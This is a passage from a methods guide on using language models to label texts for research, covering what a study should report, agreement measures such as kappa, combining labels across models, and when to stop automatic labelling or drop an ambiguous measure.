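The range is −10 to +20 points, but reaching either end requires counting the same kind of passage for one group and not for the other, which no sensible rule would do. When all the ambiguity comes from one gap in the rubric, filling that gap in each defensible way and running the analysis once for each version is more informative. The full range is better suited to ambiguity with many unrelated causes, which no short list of rules would cover.

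### What to report and when to stop

The method of combining labels can change a study's result, so the researcher should choose it before seeing that result. Otherwise it is easy to try several prompts, models and voting rules and keep the combination that supports the hypothesis. Camuffo and colleagues recommend registering the rule in advance and provide a checklist for reporting. Together with the advice of Nakamura and colleagues, it suggests that a study should publish at least:

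- the final rubric, the prompts, the exact model versions and the number of runs
- agreement between models, between people, and between models and people, calculated on a random sample of the texts
- the result from each model separately, as well as the combined result
- how often people overturned the models' labels
- the share of texts that remained ambiguous, and the range of results they allow
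- for a regression, the estimates before and after any correction based on expert labels

A study should report agreement separately for each criterion. If Dawid–Skene or GLAD gives a different result from a majority vote, the study should also report which models the method gave less weight and on what kind of text. Readers can then judge whether those models made mistakes or interpreted the criterion differently.

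The amount of checking should depend on how the researcher will use the labels. Camuffo and colleagues say that researchers doing descriptive studies should reduce and report variation between runs, prompts and models. Those making predictions should also test them on new data, and those testing hypotheses need expert labels to correct the remaining bias. For long projects, they recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and labelling it again whenever the model changes, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a new model for a change in the companies.

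The protocol also recommends stopping automatic labelling if kappa between prompts or models falls below 0.4. The researcher should then pass the texts to people or redesign the task. If people take over, two of them review each text independently and someone settles their disagreements. The threshold is sensible, but it can miss a faulty rubric. The five models with two readings had an average kappa of 0.57, so the protocol would lead to reliability weights rather than a redesign, even though one missing sentence in the rubric caused all the disagreement. A low kappa can also come from rare labels, as in the earlier example of 100 reports with few yeses. The decision to stop should therefore depend more on the reason for the disagreement than on kappa.

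Camuffo and colleagues advise against relying on models' labels for decisions such as hiring or clinical diagnosis, where a person has to be accountable. They give the same advice for constructs whose meaning experts dispute, because a study of such a construct should also describe the experts' disagreement.

In other cases, the research question determines how much ambiguity is acceptable. A range of 30% to 50% is enough to show that more than a quarter of reports discuss political risk. But it can't show whether the share rose from 35% one year to 45% the next, because each year's range would include both figures. If revising the rubric further doesn't narrow the range, the researcher can replace the measure with two clearer ones, such as any mention of a political event and a stated effect on the company's costs or sales. If neither captures what the study set out to measure, the researcher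 should drop the measure instead of choosing a voting rule that makes it look precise.
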